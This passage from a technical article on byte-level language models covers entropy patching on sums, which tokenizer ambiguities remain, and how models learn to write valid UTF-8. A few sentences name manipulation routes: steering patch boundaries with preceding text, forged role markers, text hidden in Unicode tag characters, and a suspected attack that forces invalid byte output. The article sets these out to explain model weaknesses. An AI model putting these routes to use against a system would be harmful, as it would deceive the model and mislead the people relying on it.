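| Entropy plus the measured effect of each boundary | 10% | 67.1% |
| BLT's default setting | 26% | 76.8% |

The entropy rule fails here because once the small model assigns nearly all probability to digits, the entropy can hardly exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the value for ten equally likely digits. The threshold was about that high, so the result of a sum rarely started a patch, however hard the sum was. The large network therefore did too little computation where it was most needed.

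The default setting avoids most of this loss by using more patches, which takes more computation. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) limits the finding to tight budgets and text with fixed cues such as an equals sign. When the same problems appeared in prose, the rule based on measured effects did worse than entropy alone.

Customers can't send patches to a service as they can token ids. But BLT calculates entropy from the preceding bytes, so whoever writes the text before a sum could in principle shift the patch boundaries inside it.

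### Which ambiguities remain?

| Source of ambiguity | In a model that reads bytes |
|---|---|
| Several subword splits of one string | gone, though patches can vary |
| Tokens the model never learned | mostly gone |
| Wrong encoding | remains |
| Invisible and look-alike characters | remain |
| Forged role markers | remain |
| Ill-formed output | remains |

The second row is marked "mostly" because of designs like Bolmo, which adds the vector of the longest old token ending at each byte to that byte's own vector. A token that Olmo 3 never properly learned could therefore still affect the calculation, unless the conversion repaired its vector.

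Minixhofer and colleagues point out that "tokenizer-free" is a misleading name, since UTF-8 acts as the tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 256 bytes. An earlier decoding mistake therefore still changes the model's input, and text hidden in Unicode tag characters still reaches it.

Roles are a partial exception, because a chat model that reads bytes still needs markers between messages. If these markers are extra symbols outside the 256 byte values, no merge can produce one from ordinary text. But software could convert typed marker names into the symbols, and the model may mistake imitations in ordinary characters for real markers.

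### Learning to write valid UTF-8

A model that produces single bytes also has to learn which bytes may follow each other. To study how long this takes, Moon and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter model on 80 billion tokens of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 entries with byte-fallback, so it had to spell many characters in bytes. They gave 420 saved versions of the model the first bytes of a character and examined what each one produced next.

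The model's general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion training tokens, but the validity of its UTF-8 output levelled off only after 4.2 billion. A developer who tracked only text prediction might therefore stop a small training run too early. Large models train on far more text, so the delay alone should matter little for them.

For this comparison, Moon and colleagues gave credit for unfinished characters:

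validity = (bytes in complete characters + p × bytes in the last, unfinished character) / all bytes

Here p is the fraction of the last character's bytes that are present. An output with one complete three-byte character and two of the next character's three bytes scores (3 + ⅔ × 2) / 5 = 87%. The same output fails under a strict measure because a decoder can't read all of it.

The final model scored 96.21% for common characters and 95.26% for rare ones. Accuracy depended more on the number of bytes in a character than on its rarity. Given only the first byte of an unfamiliar character, the model scored 48.2% for three-byte characters and 0% for four-byte ones. In all 43 four-byte cases, it produced the bytes of a heart emoji, the only four-byte character in its training data.

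Larger open models also had trouble in this test:

| Model | Validity with partial credit | Strict validity | Intended character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues' model | 93.5% | 39.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0% | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.7% | 89.8% | 0.5% |

The last column comes from a test in which a sentence made clear which character should follow. Models with small vocabularies did best, probably because they spell characters in bytes more often. A model with a large vocabulary usually writes a common Chinese character as one token, so starting partway through the character is unfamiliar to it. These scores probably overstate how often such a model would fail in normal use. Moon and colleagues suspect that an attacker could use rare byte sequences to push a model into a stream of invalid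 output, but they didn't test this.

Constraining output at the byte level can guarantee valid UTF-8, but not the correct character. In 51 failures, the model assigned the correct ending a higher overall probability but produced a wrong byte because it chose one step at a time. Every wrong byte was a valid continuation, so the constraint would not have blocked it.
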